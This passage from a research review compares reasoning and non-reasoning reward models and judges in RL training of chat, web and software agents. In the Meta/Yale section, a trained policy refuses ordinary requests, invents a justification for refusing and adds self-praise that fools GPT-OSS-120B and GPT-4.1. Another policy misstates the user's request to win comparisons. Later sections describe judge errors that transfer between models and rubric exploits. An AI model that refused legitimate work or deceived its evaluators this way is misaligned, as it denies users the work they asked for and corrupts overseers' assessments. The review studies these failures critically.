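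The other three policy tests were online. The Qwen team trained policies with two versions of its 30-billion-parameter judge and tested them on Arena Hard v2. The policy trained with the judge that had learned only from verdicts scored 62.0% on creative writing and 19.1% on hard prompts. The policy trained with the judge that had also learned from human reasons scored 69.1% and 21.2%. The difference on creative writing is well outside the confidence intervals, but the intervals overlap on hard prompts. A language model grades both parts, so its preferences may account for some of the gain.

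Lai and colleagues tested their policies on eight benchmarks. Five have exact checks and cover mathematics, science, code and instruction following. Language models grade the other three, which cover conversation. The results can therefore be separated by kind of grading. The averages below come from the published scores.

| Judge used to train the policy | Five exact checks | Three graded by language models |
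|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained as a judge | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with R-Align | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained as a judge | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained with R-Align | 57.0 | 69.5 |

R-Align beats training on verdicts in both columns and at both sizes, which is good evidence that supervising the reasons helps. However, all the improvement over the starting policy is in the right-hand column. On the exact checks, every trained policy scores lower on average than the starting policy, and R-Align only makes the drop smaller than training on verdicts does. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, the drop under R-Align is even larger than with a judge that had no special training. The training prompts were mostly conversational, which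 may explain some of the decline, but the pattern is also what one would expect if part of the gain came from writing answers that language models rate highly.

EnGRICH did better on this point. Li and colleagues trained policies for 100 steps and tested them on IFEval, which checks responses with code. The starting policy scored 84.8%. Training with the verdict-only judge lowered this to 83.7%, and training with the EnGRICH judge raised it to 87.1%. The EnGRICH policy also scored highest on the two benchmarks that language models grade. It scored 42.8% on AlpacaEval2 and 21.4% on Arena-Hard's creative writing, compared with 40.5% and 19.2% for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge.

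A hundred training steps may be too few for a policy to find a rare exploit, and benchmark averages might not show one. The reference reasons also come from responses that predate the policy's training, so they may not cover faults it develops later.

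## Training runs measured by whether agents complete tasks

Agents provide the strongest case for reasoning reward models. A program can often check whether an agent finished its task, but not which of its many actions helped. Early in training, most attempts fail. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sampled a small model's attempts at several kinds of long task and found that 96.5% failed. In 85.6% of the groups that GRPO would have compared, no attempt succeeded, so the program's check would have provided no training signal from those groups. Human annotators and a strong language model judged that 72.2% of the actions in the failed attempts carried useful information, for instance because they made measurable progress. A reward model that reads the whole attempt could reward those actions.

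Success rates are good evidence that training worked, because they measure what developers want from an agent, but they are weaker evidence about why it worked. Using a reasoning reward model usually introduces other changes too, such as feedback on more of each attempt, knowledge from the larger model used to train it as a judge, extra attempts, or training examples that the exact check could not use. Researchers have to hold these constant to show that the written reasoning caused the improvement, and few have.

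### From one answer to a whole trajectory

A reward model for chat reads a prompt and an answer, but one for agents may have to read dozens of actions and their results, such as web pages, program output or screenshots. In the nuclear-test example, the agent wrote that the Britannica entry mentioned 185 Hiroshima bombs, although it had never opened the entry. A reward model can detect this only by comparing the agent's claims with its tool calls. The longer record also contains more text written by the policy that could mislead the judge, and a verifier for the agent benchmark Gaia2 did fail during training.

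Developers often shorten the record to save computation. The judge in *OpenWebRL* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, reads the tool calls and their feedback but sees only recent screenshots. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), the judge sees only the instruction and the final screenshot. Training on its raw verdicts raised the average success rate across three benchmarks by about 7.5 percentage points. Modelling the judge's errors and correcting the rewards for them increased the gain to 12.6 points.

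Working out which actions deserve the reward is called credit assignment. A single score per attempt doesn't solve this, because every action in the attempt gets the same advantage. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two consequences for agents that fix software. An agent that repeatedly tries to open non-existent files can still recover and pass the tests, so the score doesn't discourage the error. Another agent may write a useful script to reproduce the bug, make a mistake at the end, and get the same zero as an agent that did nothing useful.

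The alternative is to score each step. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, give step $t$ the reward

$$r_t = w\,\mathbf{1}[t=T]\,E + (1-w)\,p_t$$

where $E$ is the result of the exact check, $p_t$ is the score for the step, $T$ is the last step and $w$ sets the balance between the two. Training then credits each action with the rewards from that step onwards. Suppose $w$ is 0.5 and an agent makes a sound search that scores 0.4, followed by a wrong guess that scores nothing. The search is credited with 0.2 and the guess with zero, so training can encourage one without encouraging the other. Step scores can also separate attempts that all reached the right answer, some more carefully than others.

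The reward that follows an action is an imperfect measure of that action, because it depends partly on later actions, how the environment responds and how long the attempt lasts. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives step-level estimates less weight when this kind of variation dominates. Scoring every step of eight 20-step attempts also takes 160 judgements, whereas scoring each attempt as a whole takes eight.

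An agent may also collect the same reward repeatedly. If finding a product's price earns 0.1, an agent that looks it up five times could earn 0.5. Zhang and colleagues reduce this incentive by giving part of the reward only the first time an agent meets a condition.

### One score for the whole trajectory: Agent-RRM

Fan and colleagues built Agent-RRM from Qwen3-8B, the same model they trained as the agent. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged trajectories from several different agents. They first trained Agent-RRM to reproduce 28,000 of these judgements, then trained it with GRPO on 90,000 examples.

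The reward model first writes a reasoning trace on whether the agent called tools when it needed them, used them correctly and verified its guesses. It then gives a critique and a score.

Fan and colleagues tested three uses of these judgements:

- **Critique only.** The agent reads the critique and tries again, with no training.
- **Score only.** Training adds the score to the exact reward with its weight of 0.3, so a wrong answer reached by a perfect process still earns less than any right answer.
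- **Score and critique.** During training, the agent makes eight attempts at each question, reads a critique of each and makes eight revised attempts. GRPO compares all 16. After training, the agent works without critiques.

Before reinforcement learning, all the trained agents learned to imitate the same 55,600 successful trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows five of the 12 benchmarks and the average of the published scores on all 12. GAIA tests multi-step assistant tasks, WebWalkerQA and xbench test web search, Bamboogle has factual questions that need several steps, and AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition.

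| Agent | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | xbench | Bamboogle | AIME 2024 | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 21.4% | 29.0% | 9.0% | 53.6% | 46.7% | 43.4% |
| Same model, retry with critique | 25.2% | 35.5% | 15.0% | 61.6% | 56.7% | 49.1% |
| Trained with exact reward | 34.0% | 43.5% | 32.0% | 61.6% | 50.0% | 52.3% |
| Trained with exact reward and score | 36.9% | 45.3% | 41.0% | 72.8% | 53.3% | 55.9% |
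| Trained with exact reward, score and critique | 43.7% | 46.2% | 43.0% | 76.8% | 60.0% | 58.1% |

Adding the score to the exact reward improved results on 11 of the 12 benchmarks. On the other, grade-school mathematics, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 94.1%. Adding the critiques raised the average by another 2.2 points. On GAIA, the resulting agent matched a 14-billion-parameter model trained with ARPO, another reinforcement learning method for agents.

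Individual results are noisy. The GAIA test used 103 tasks, so the rise from 34.0% to 36.9% is a difference of three tasks, and a 95% confidence interval around a score of 40% would extend more than nine points either way. The consistent gains across benchmarks are more convincing than any single gain. The scoring is also fairly reliable, because a language model only had to compare each final answer with a known one.

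Fan and colleagues varied the weight given to the score and measured results on AIME 2024 and xbench. Results improved as the weight rose from zero, levelled off between 0.2 and 0.4, and declined slightly at 0.5. They suggest that a large weight makes the agent concentrate more on intermediate steps and less on finishing the task.

The comparison between training with and without the score is fairly well controlled, and it shows that the score contains useful information. It doesn't show that the reasoning trace made the score better, because Fan and colleagues did not train a version of Agent-RRM that scores without writing a trace first. Some of the information may simply have come from GPT-OSS-120B. The further gain from critiques is harder to interpret because the agent trained with them learned from twice as many attempts per question.

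It is also unclear how much the critiques themselves helped the untrained agent, because no agent in the comparison tried again without one. In one of the paper's examples, the agent corrected its answer even though the critique missed its mistake. The question was how many hours each of four painters worked on a mansion if they worked three-eighths of a day, every day for three weeks. The agent calculated 189 hours and then wrongly divided by four. The critique objected only that one of the agent's programs had printed no output, but the agent gave the correct answer, 189, on its second attempt.

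### A score for each action

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained web agents with a reward model that reasons in writing about individual actions. In each of ten rounds, the agent worked on 256 tasks on live websites, and the researchers recorded the situations it reached. For each situation, the agent then proposed several possible next actions. The reward model received the task, the earlier actions and a screenshot with the proposed click marked. It reasoned about whether the action would help, then scored it 1 or 0. The researchers used these scores to train the agent with GRPO, which compares the proposals with one another.

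This is a simple answer to the credit problem, because all the actions in a group start from the same situation and nothing that happens later affects their rewards. But the agent never carries out the proposed actions during this stage, so the reward model has to predict whether a click will help. An action that looks sensible but leads nowhere can still earn the full reward.

Training with a reward model that reasons in writing raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's success rate on the WebVoyager benchmark from 27.5% to 42.4%. Training the policy to imitate its own successful attempts reached 29.7%, and training with a rule-based reward reached 34.7%. The rule-based reward compared each proposed action with the one taken in a successful attempt, so it could penalise other valid actions and could not use failed attempts.

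He and colleagues also ran a comparison in which every method trained only on situations from successful attempts.

| Reward for each action | Situations used in training | Success on WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 27.5% |
| Match with a successful attempt | Successful attempts | 34.7% |
| Judgement by Qwen3-VL-4B | Successful attempts | 36.6% |
| Judgement by GPT-5-mini | Successful attempts | 36.8% |
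| Judgement (full method) | Successful and failed attempts | 42.4% |

On the same data, the reward models beat the rule by only about two points, so most of the full method's 7.7-point lead over the rule came from the additional situations. That is still an advantage of using a judge, since the rule cannot score actions in failed attempts. But both judges wrote out their reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether verdicts without written reasoning would have worked as well.

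The two judges produced almost equally good policies, although Qwen3-VL-4B was much more lenient, with an average reward above 0.7 compared with around 0.5 for GPT-5-mini. He and colleagues attribute the similar results to GRPO, which uses only the differences in reward within a group. The lenient judge was also no larger than the policy it helped to train.

On Online-Mind2Web, a different set of web tasks, the 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the full method scored 28.8%, slightly below the 29.9% reached with the rule. GPT-5 judged whether each attempt had succeeded, using the trajectory and its screenshots. A policy that had learned to make its attempts look successful could therefore score too high, although GPT-5 did not give the rewards in the 4-billion-parameter comparison with Qwen3-VL-4B.

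An earlier experiment with phone apps used programs to check whether the agent completed its tasks. In *GUI-Shepherd*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) had people label individual actions as helpful or unhelpful, and had GPT-4o write rationales for the labels. They trained a reward model on 52,000 of these examples and used it to score every action during online training with proximal policy optimization. Success on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks rose from 32.8% to 40.5%. With the same method but a reward only for the final outcome, success reached 37.0%, or about four fewer tasks.

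The step-level reward was more frequent than the outcome reward, and it also carried information about the test environment that the outcome reward lacked. Half of the reward model's human-labelled examples came from that environment, AndroidWorld.

Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of the rationale, though not in reinforcement learning. They trained one reward model to give only a label and another to write a rationale before the label. On recorded phone tasks, each model chose among three actions proposed by an agent. The label-only model chose the right type of action 80.9% of the time and matched the complete action 64.9% of the time. The model that wrote rationales scored 81.1% and 65.2%. The agent's own ranking of its proposals did almost as well, at 80.8% and 64.8%.

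Better labels seemed to matter more than the rationale. When the reward model chose actions on AndroidWorld, success was 33.6% with labels from GPT-4o and 36.2% with human labels. The rationale helped only slightly when the model chose among three actions. That is one of the few direct tests of its effect, and it gives little reason to credit the rationale with the 7.7-point improvement. The rationale could still help more in training, where a policy has many chances to find the reward model's errors.

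### Selecting examples for a software agent to copy

A judge can also shape an agent without supplying a reward to reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues used one to build a better set of examples for a 36-billion-parameter model that fixes bugs. At each turn, the model proposed three or five actions. A reasoning model, Seed-1.6-thinking, gave each action up to four points on each of four criteria, all with a weight of 0.25:

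- **Workflow:** whether the action follows the recommended steps, such as running tests and reproducing the bug.
- **Information gain:** whether it moves the task forward or is likely to produce useful evidence.
- **Strategic view:** whether it draws on what the agent has already learned to plan the next steps.
- **Error control:** whether it avoids careless errors and unproductive loops.

The agent carried out the action with the highest total and moved to the next turn. In another version, the judge compared segments of five or seven actions, including their results, and kept the segment that won most often. In both versions, the finished trajectory entered the training set only if its code passed all the tests.

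The model then learned to imitate 500 of these trajectories, while a comparison model learned from 500 trajectories selected by the tests alone. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Avoidable errors include opening files that don't exist.

| How the training examples were selected | Problems solved | Average turns | Attempts with avoidable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
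| Tests alone | 36.6% | 35.2 | 32.7% |
| Best of three actions at each turn | 39.3% | 34.3 | 31.3% |
| Best of five actions at each turn | 42.6% | 32.0 | 27.8% |
| Best of three seven-action segments | 40.2% | 33.8 | 28.2% |
| Best of three five-action segments | 40.5% | 33.8 | 27.4% |

Before this training, the model solved 28.0% of the problems. Choosing the best of five actions raised that by 14.6 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for the tests alone. The trained agents also made fewer of the errors that tests on the final code cannot detect.

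The judge's choices must have contributed to the difference, because sampling extra actions and picking among them at random would produce ordinary attempts. But the judge also saw the correct fix for each bug. Huang and colleagues say this helped it favour actions that made real progress, since the fix shows which files need to change. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing the fix from the effect of the criteria or the reasoning.

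A judge can help train a model that is better at programming than it is, at least when the judge is given the answer. Another experiment started with a stronger version of the model, which already solved 48.0% of the problems, while the judge could solve only 43%. Training on examples selected by tests alone lowered the model's score to 46.8%, while using the judge raised it to 50.6%.

This procedure is much less open to exploitation than online reinforcement learning because the judge selects examples only once, from attempts by the original model, and every example must also pass the tests. As in the offline test of STEP-GRM, the judge never scores the updated policy's output. The gains of Huang and colleagues therefore show that a judge can recognise useful actions, but not that it would remain reliable in online training. They left its use in reinforcement learning to future work. According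 to the summary in *SWE-MILE* (2026), *SWE-TRACE* (2026) takes this step by training a reward model to follow rubrics written for each software problem and adding its scores to the test results in GRPO.

### Detailed rewards without much written reasoning

In online training, the reward can respond to new mistakes as the policy changes, which partly offsets this risk. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared online and offline training with the same reward, aiming to make agents safer when they receive harmful requests, misleading tool results or ambiguous instructions.

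GPT-5.1 wrote a rubric for each of 2,353 training tasks, most of them harmful requests. The rubrics cover whether the agent chooses safe tools, passes them safe and correct inputs, gives a safe final response, and helps with legitimate requests. During training, programs checked nearly all the criteria, for instance by looking for a required tool call. A language model judged only whether the agent had refused. The reward was a weighted average of the scores in these four areas, and GRPO compared eight trajectories per task.

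The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. Average risk combines four safety benchmarks, and lower is better. Tool use measures how accurately the agent calls functions.

| Training | Average risk | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| RUBAS reward, online | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| RUBAS reward, offline preference pairs | 37.6% | 60.7% |
| Simple rules, online | 24.2% | 80.8% |
| Verdicts from a safety model, online | 26.0% | 79.2% |

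With the same reward, online training produced safer agents and harmed tool use less than offline training, in which the policy learned from the best and worst of 12 responses by the original model. RUBAS's more detailed reward also beat two coarser ones, but only slightly on the larger Qwen3-14B, where average risk was 24.8% with RUBAS and 26.4% with simple rules. On a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, both coarser rewards destroyed the agent's ability to use tools, while RUBAS lowered risk from 37.1% to 28.2% and slightly improved tool use.

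Loye and colleagues then removed one part of the rubric at a time. Without the check on the final response, the safety score (100% minus the average risk) fell from 84.1% to 72.1%. Without the check on tool inputs, the safety score rose to 90.3%, but tool use fell to 75.7%. An agent can look safer on these benchmarks partly by doing less, so the reward also needs to measure helpfulness.

They also subtracted 0.6 from the reward whenever the reasoning before the final response was empty, because a policy might otherwise stop writing out its reasoning to avoid breaking safety rules.

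RUBAS is good evidence for breaking a reward into specific criteria, but it provides little evidence about judges that reason during training, because the language model did most of its work beforehand, when it wrote the rubrics. TRCA also uses a language model to prepare its criteria in advance. No judge model runs during training, yet TRCA improved a 7-billion-parameter agent's score on the WebShop shopping benchmark by 6.0% to 12.6% over competing methods.

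In their question-answering experiments, Xu and colleagues replaced the judge with fixed rules, which checked, for example, whether an agent's evidence matched a passage in its sources. They trained with the exact reward alone for 50 updates and then added the results of these checks. Accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, reached 60.18%, compared with 57.73% for ordinary GRPO. Adding Agent-RRM's score to the exact reward had raised accuracy on the same benchmark from 65.8% to 67.9%. More detailed feedback can therefore produce a gain of about two points on this benchmark without any written reasoning from a reward model. However, the two experiments used different models and training data, so they don't show that fixed rules are as good as a reasoning judge.

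## Training runs checked by a judge that gives no reward

A program can measure progress on many agent tasks, but not on essays or medical answers. For these, researchers use a reference judge, usually a stronger model than the one that supplies the reward, to score saved versions of the policy on new prompts. If the judge's scores fall while the reward rises, the policy is hacking the reward.

Researchers often have the reference judge label the reward models' training data too, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did in their work on overoptimization. The reward models are then easy to compare because they all learn from the same judge's labels. But the judge is also a model, so its labels can be wrong, and a policy may learn to exploit it as well.

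### The Meta and Yale study

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale University used this design in March 2026 to compare reasoning and non-reasoning reward models. Their reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, set to reason at length before scoring a response from 0 to 9. They collected about 164,000 of its judgements and trained Qwen3 models of several sizes on them.

The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to copy the reference judge's reasoning along with its score. They then went through GRPO with the reward

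$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

where $s$ is the reference judge's score, $\hat s$ is the score from the judge in training, and 81 is the largest possible squared error. A judge that was three points off still earned 0.89, and one that gave no usable score earned −1. This second stage mostly cured formatting faults, such as endless repetition, which fell from 5–10% of outputs to under 1%.

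The policies started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. GRPO compared eight attempts at each prompt and used no KL penalty. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, and a run of that length took about 120 hours. The reference judge then scored the policies on 1,000 prompts not used in training.

Every run trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in reward hacking. Most policies eventually got the maximum reward of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it.

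Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also came close to the maximum reward, but this time the reference judge's scores kept rising too. They rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. Taken alone, these curves would be strong evidence that reasoning makes a reward trustworthy.

### What the high-scoring policy had learned

Liu and colleagues then read about 100 outputs of the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused the user's request, made up a reason for refusing, and added a favorable assessment of its own response, written as if by someone else. In one case, a user asked for an essay on the habits that make a person successful. The policy didn't write the essay, but the reference judge gave its response 9 out of 9.

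In its rationale for that case, the reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, repeated the invented justification as though it were a real rule, correctly inferred from it that the response should have declined, and said it saw no adversarial content. Its prompt already told it to look for text written to win a high score. The researchers changed the prompt's format and wording, added rules aimed at this pattern, and put rules in the system message, which models learn to give priority. None of these changes made GPT-OSS-120B notice the exploit.

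The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. On its 250 creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) but behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the 500 harder prompts, where the competitor is the stronger o3-mini, it scored 39.1%. The policies that started from the two Qwen models did less well on Arena-Hard, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the starting models.

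Papers on reward models often use Arena-Hard or a similar benchmark to show that their policies improved. *CE-RM* (2026), for example, trains Qwen3-8B with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning reward model and measures the result on Arena-Hard, citing the benchmark's strong correlation with human judgements. But that correlation was measured on models that had not been trained against a similar judge. After the Meta and Yale result, a high score can't rule out that a policy is cheating, though it doesn't prove it either, so somebody has to read the outputs to check.

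### Which features of the judge mattered

Liu and colleagues varied the judge in several ways. For each judge, the table shows its agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test set (100 is perfect, 0 is chance) and the outcome of training.

| Judge that gave the reward | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
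| 4B, copied reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, copied reasoning, about 982 tokens | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, copied reasoning, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Lower on average than with 982 tokens |
| 8B, copied reasoning, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | Worse reward hacking than with 200 tokens |
| 4B, reasoning from reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning from reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

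A judge's agreement with the reference judge on fixed examples predicted almost nothing about how well the policies trained with it would do. The non-reasoning judge that read rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B had the highest agreement, but its policies still ended up reward hacking. The 4-billion-parameter judge with copied reasoning agreed with the reference judge less often than either 14-billion-parameter judge, yet its policies scored far better.

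The judges in the last two rows also reasoned before scoring, but they learned to do so through reinforcement learning on the scores, without seeing the reference judge's reasoning. Policies trained with them behaved like those trained with non-reasoning judges, so reasoning alone was not enough. An untrained Qwen3-4B that reasoned before scoring did no better. Policies trained with it quickly earned higher rewards but improved little according to the reference judge.

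Among judges with copied reasoning, longer reasoning gave better results. Policies trained with the 43-token judge reached high rewards sooner than those trained with the 200-token judge, but their scores from the reference judge fell further. Judges with longer reasoning also agreed more with the reference judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra text helped directly or only by making the judge a better copy. Policies trained with the smallest judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, still declined, though they peaked higher and showed milder reward hacking than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart.

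The researchers tested a KL penalty on the Llama policy with the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, at weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Reward hacking appeared at every weight. They did not report the same test with a reasoning judge, so it is unknown whether a penalty would have kept the policy from finding the strategy that fooled GPT-OSS-120B. In theory, a penalty only reduces the odds of a rare exploit, so the outcome would probably depend largely on how often the starting Llama model refuses harmless requests.

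Pairwise judging led to the same overall result. A judge with 8 billion parameters agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on the better response 94.8% of the time with reasoning and 90.0% without. Each attempt's reward was its win rate against the other seven in its group, which made training about six times slower than with direct scores. Only training with the reasoning judge produced a policy that GPT-OSS-120B rated highly. That policy scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing and 86.2% on its hard prompts, nearly level with o3 on both.

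This policy had learned a variant suited to comparisons. Its outputs misrepresented the user's request by adding requirements that its own response met and the competing response did not, and they again contained praise for themselves. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own. The policy also won on the hard prompts, where Arena-Hard tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two responses. This step gives little protection if the judge has been misled about the task.

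### A better reward, or flaws that the judges share?

The study supports two readings. The first is that reasoning improves the reward, and the exploit is a separate problem that appeared late in training. The milder decline with the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge and the benefit of longer reasoning both fit this reading. The slow gains before step 700 may have been real improvements in the policies' answers.

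On the second reading, the reasoning judges became such close copies of the reference judge that they make the same errors. A policy trained against a non-reasoning judge learns to exploit errors that the reference judge doesn't make, so the score from the reference judge drops and the exploitation becomes visible. A policy trained against a close copy exploits errors that both judges make, so both scores rise and the design can't detect the exploitation.

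The second reading explains more of the results, including the failure of judges that reasoned without copying, which the first does not explain. The sudden rise after step 700 also looks more like the discovery of a trick than like steady learning. But the two readings could both be true, and only an independent assessment of the policies from before the rise could show how much they had really improved.

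An experiment with the opposite ranking supports the same conclusion. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Their reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had learned to predict, without reasoning, which of two Reddit stories got more votes. It agreed with the votes 79% of the time on stories it had not seen. They used its verdicts to train Qwen3 reward models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, some to answer directly and some to reason first.

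The researchers trained the policies with online direct preference optimization. At each step, a policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the reward model chose one, and training made the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The reward model compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs for which the two verdicts cancelled out.

The reasoning reward models were more accurate on fixed examples at every size, but in training, the direct reward models produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, as measured by the reference judge. Their average lead at the peak was 126 Elo points, which means winning about two thirds of the time. Five of the eight differences were clearly larger than the uncertainty in the comparisons. After their peak, policies trained with reasoning reward models lost 130 points on average, compared with 60 for those trained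 with direct ones.

More training could make a reasoning reward model a worse source of reward. Raychev and colleagues saved copies of a 4-billion-parameter reward model at several stages of training. The copy that was 79.2% accurate on fixed examples produced a better policy than a later copy that was 82.3% accurate.

The two studies' conflicting results on reasoning could both be explained if the reward model most like the reference judge wins. In Liu and colleagues' study, the reference judge reasoned, and the judges that had copied its reasoning won. In Raychev and colleagues' study, the reference judge did not reason, and the reward models trained in the same direct format won. In both studies, the reward models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning on verdicts did worse. This explanation is only a conjecture, since the studies also differ in task, training method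 and length, but Raychev and colleagues raise it as a possible cause of their result.

Their follow-up check makes it more plausible. They had a different Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, compare the best policies from two of the matched pairs on 80 prompts. It chose the policy trained with a direct reward model 42 times (52.5%), which is not distinguishable from chance. High scores from the reference judge did not guarantee varied writing either. In one run with a direct reward model, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line.

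Larger reward models generally produced better policies regardless of the verdict's format, even when the reward model was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best direct reward model was the largest, with 14 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues likewise found that larger reward models delay reward hacking but do not stop it.

### How far exploits transfer between judges

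If judges share flaws, an exploit found against one should work on others. In the Meta and Yale study, the Llama policy's exploit transferred from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge to GPT-OSS-120B, and from there to GPT-4.1. The small judge had learned its reasoning from GPT-OSS-120B, which makes the first transfer less surprising. The second transfer was to a judge with a different prompt, set of tasks and form of verdict. But OpenAI made both larger models, so the result doesn't show how well the exploit would work on judges from other developers.

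Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested transfer between model families with a more reliable reference, the known answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The judges saw only the problem and the policy's solution, and answered yes or no without reasoning. Over 150 steps with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, the share of a small policy's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

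Here the exploits were ordinary mistakes in confident, fluent solutions. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one solution in which the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Wang then showed a judge from another family, Llama-3.2-3B, the wrong answers that the Qwen judges had accepted. Results are on a scale where 0 is the Llama judge's normal error rate and 1 means that it accepts every wrong answer. Answers accepted by the weakest Qwen judge scored 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies, so they did not transfer. Answers accepted by the two stronger Qwen judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36, although the higher figures include some correct answers that the scoring program had misread. According to Wang, a related study by Zhou (2026) also found that such errors transfer across families.

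This suggests that stronger judges share more of their mistakes with other judges than weak judges do. It would also explain why the most alarming transfer came from a policy trained against a capable judge. However, no judge in Wang's experiments reasoned before its verdict. Reasoning can remove errors like the judge's error in the example above, which it would have avoided by redoing the last sum. Reasoning did not help against the Llama policy because that policy's exploit gave the judge false premises to reason from.

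### Weak and strong verifiers with the same rubrics

Using reference judges from several developers reduces the risk that they all share one model's flaws. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check policies that answered medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric. During training, a separate verifier model decided which criteria the response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

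They trained Qwen2.5-7B in separate runs with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On responses from the untrained policy, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while the strong verifier agreed on 92.1% in each field. Both verifiers had to write an explanation before each verdict, so requiring an explanation was not enough to make the weak verifier reliable.

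With the weak verifier, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. To measure how much of the new reward was undeserved, Mahmoud and colleagues compared versions of the policy 25 steps apart and looked only at criteria for which it had just begun to get credit:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

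| Verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Late in training with the weak verifier, most of the newly earned reward was for criteria that the whole panel considered unmet. This share may have risen partly because real improvements became rarer, so that the verifier's ordinary mistakes made up more of the new credit even if they were no more frequent. But the panel's score stalled while the reward kept climbing, so the policy must have been gaining from the verifier's errors. Repeating the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave almost the same rise, about 25 percentage points.

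Results were similar on HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics. The policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The one trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

The policies got undeserved credit in simple ways. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 53,447 undeserved credits. In 36.0%, the response met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 34.6%, the verifier gave credit for something that the response implied or left out. In 29.4%, the response was on the right topic but did not make the required point. The weak verifier made about seven times as many such errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Here, too, different judges seem to make the same kinds of error even when their error rates differ greatly.

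### Strong verification of an incomplete rubric

Even a perfect verifier checks only what the rubric contains. To test the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy before and after training with the strong verifier. With the rubric, the panel's three judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model on 78.4%.

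| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weighting of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90% of the weight was on criteria for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% was on criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but slightly lowered the share of avoidance criteria they met, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The responses became almost three times as long and contained more false claims.

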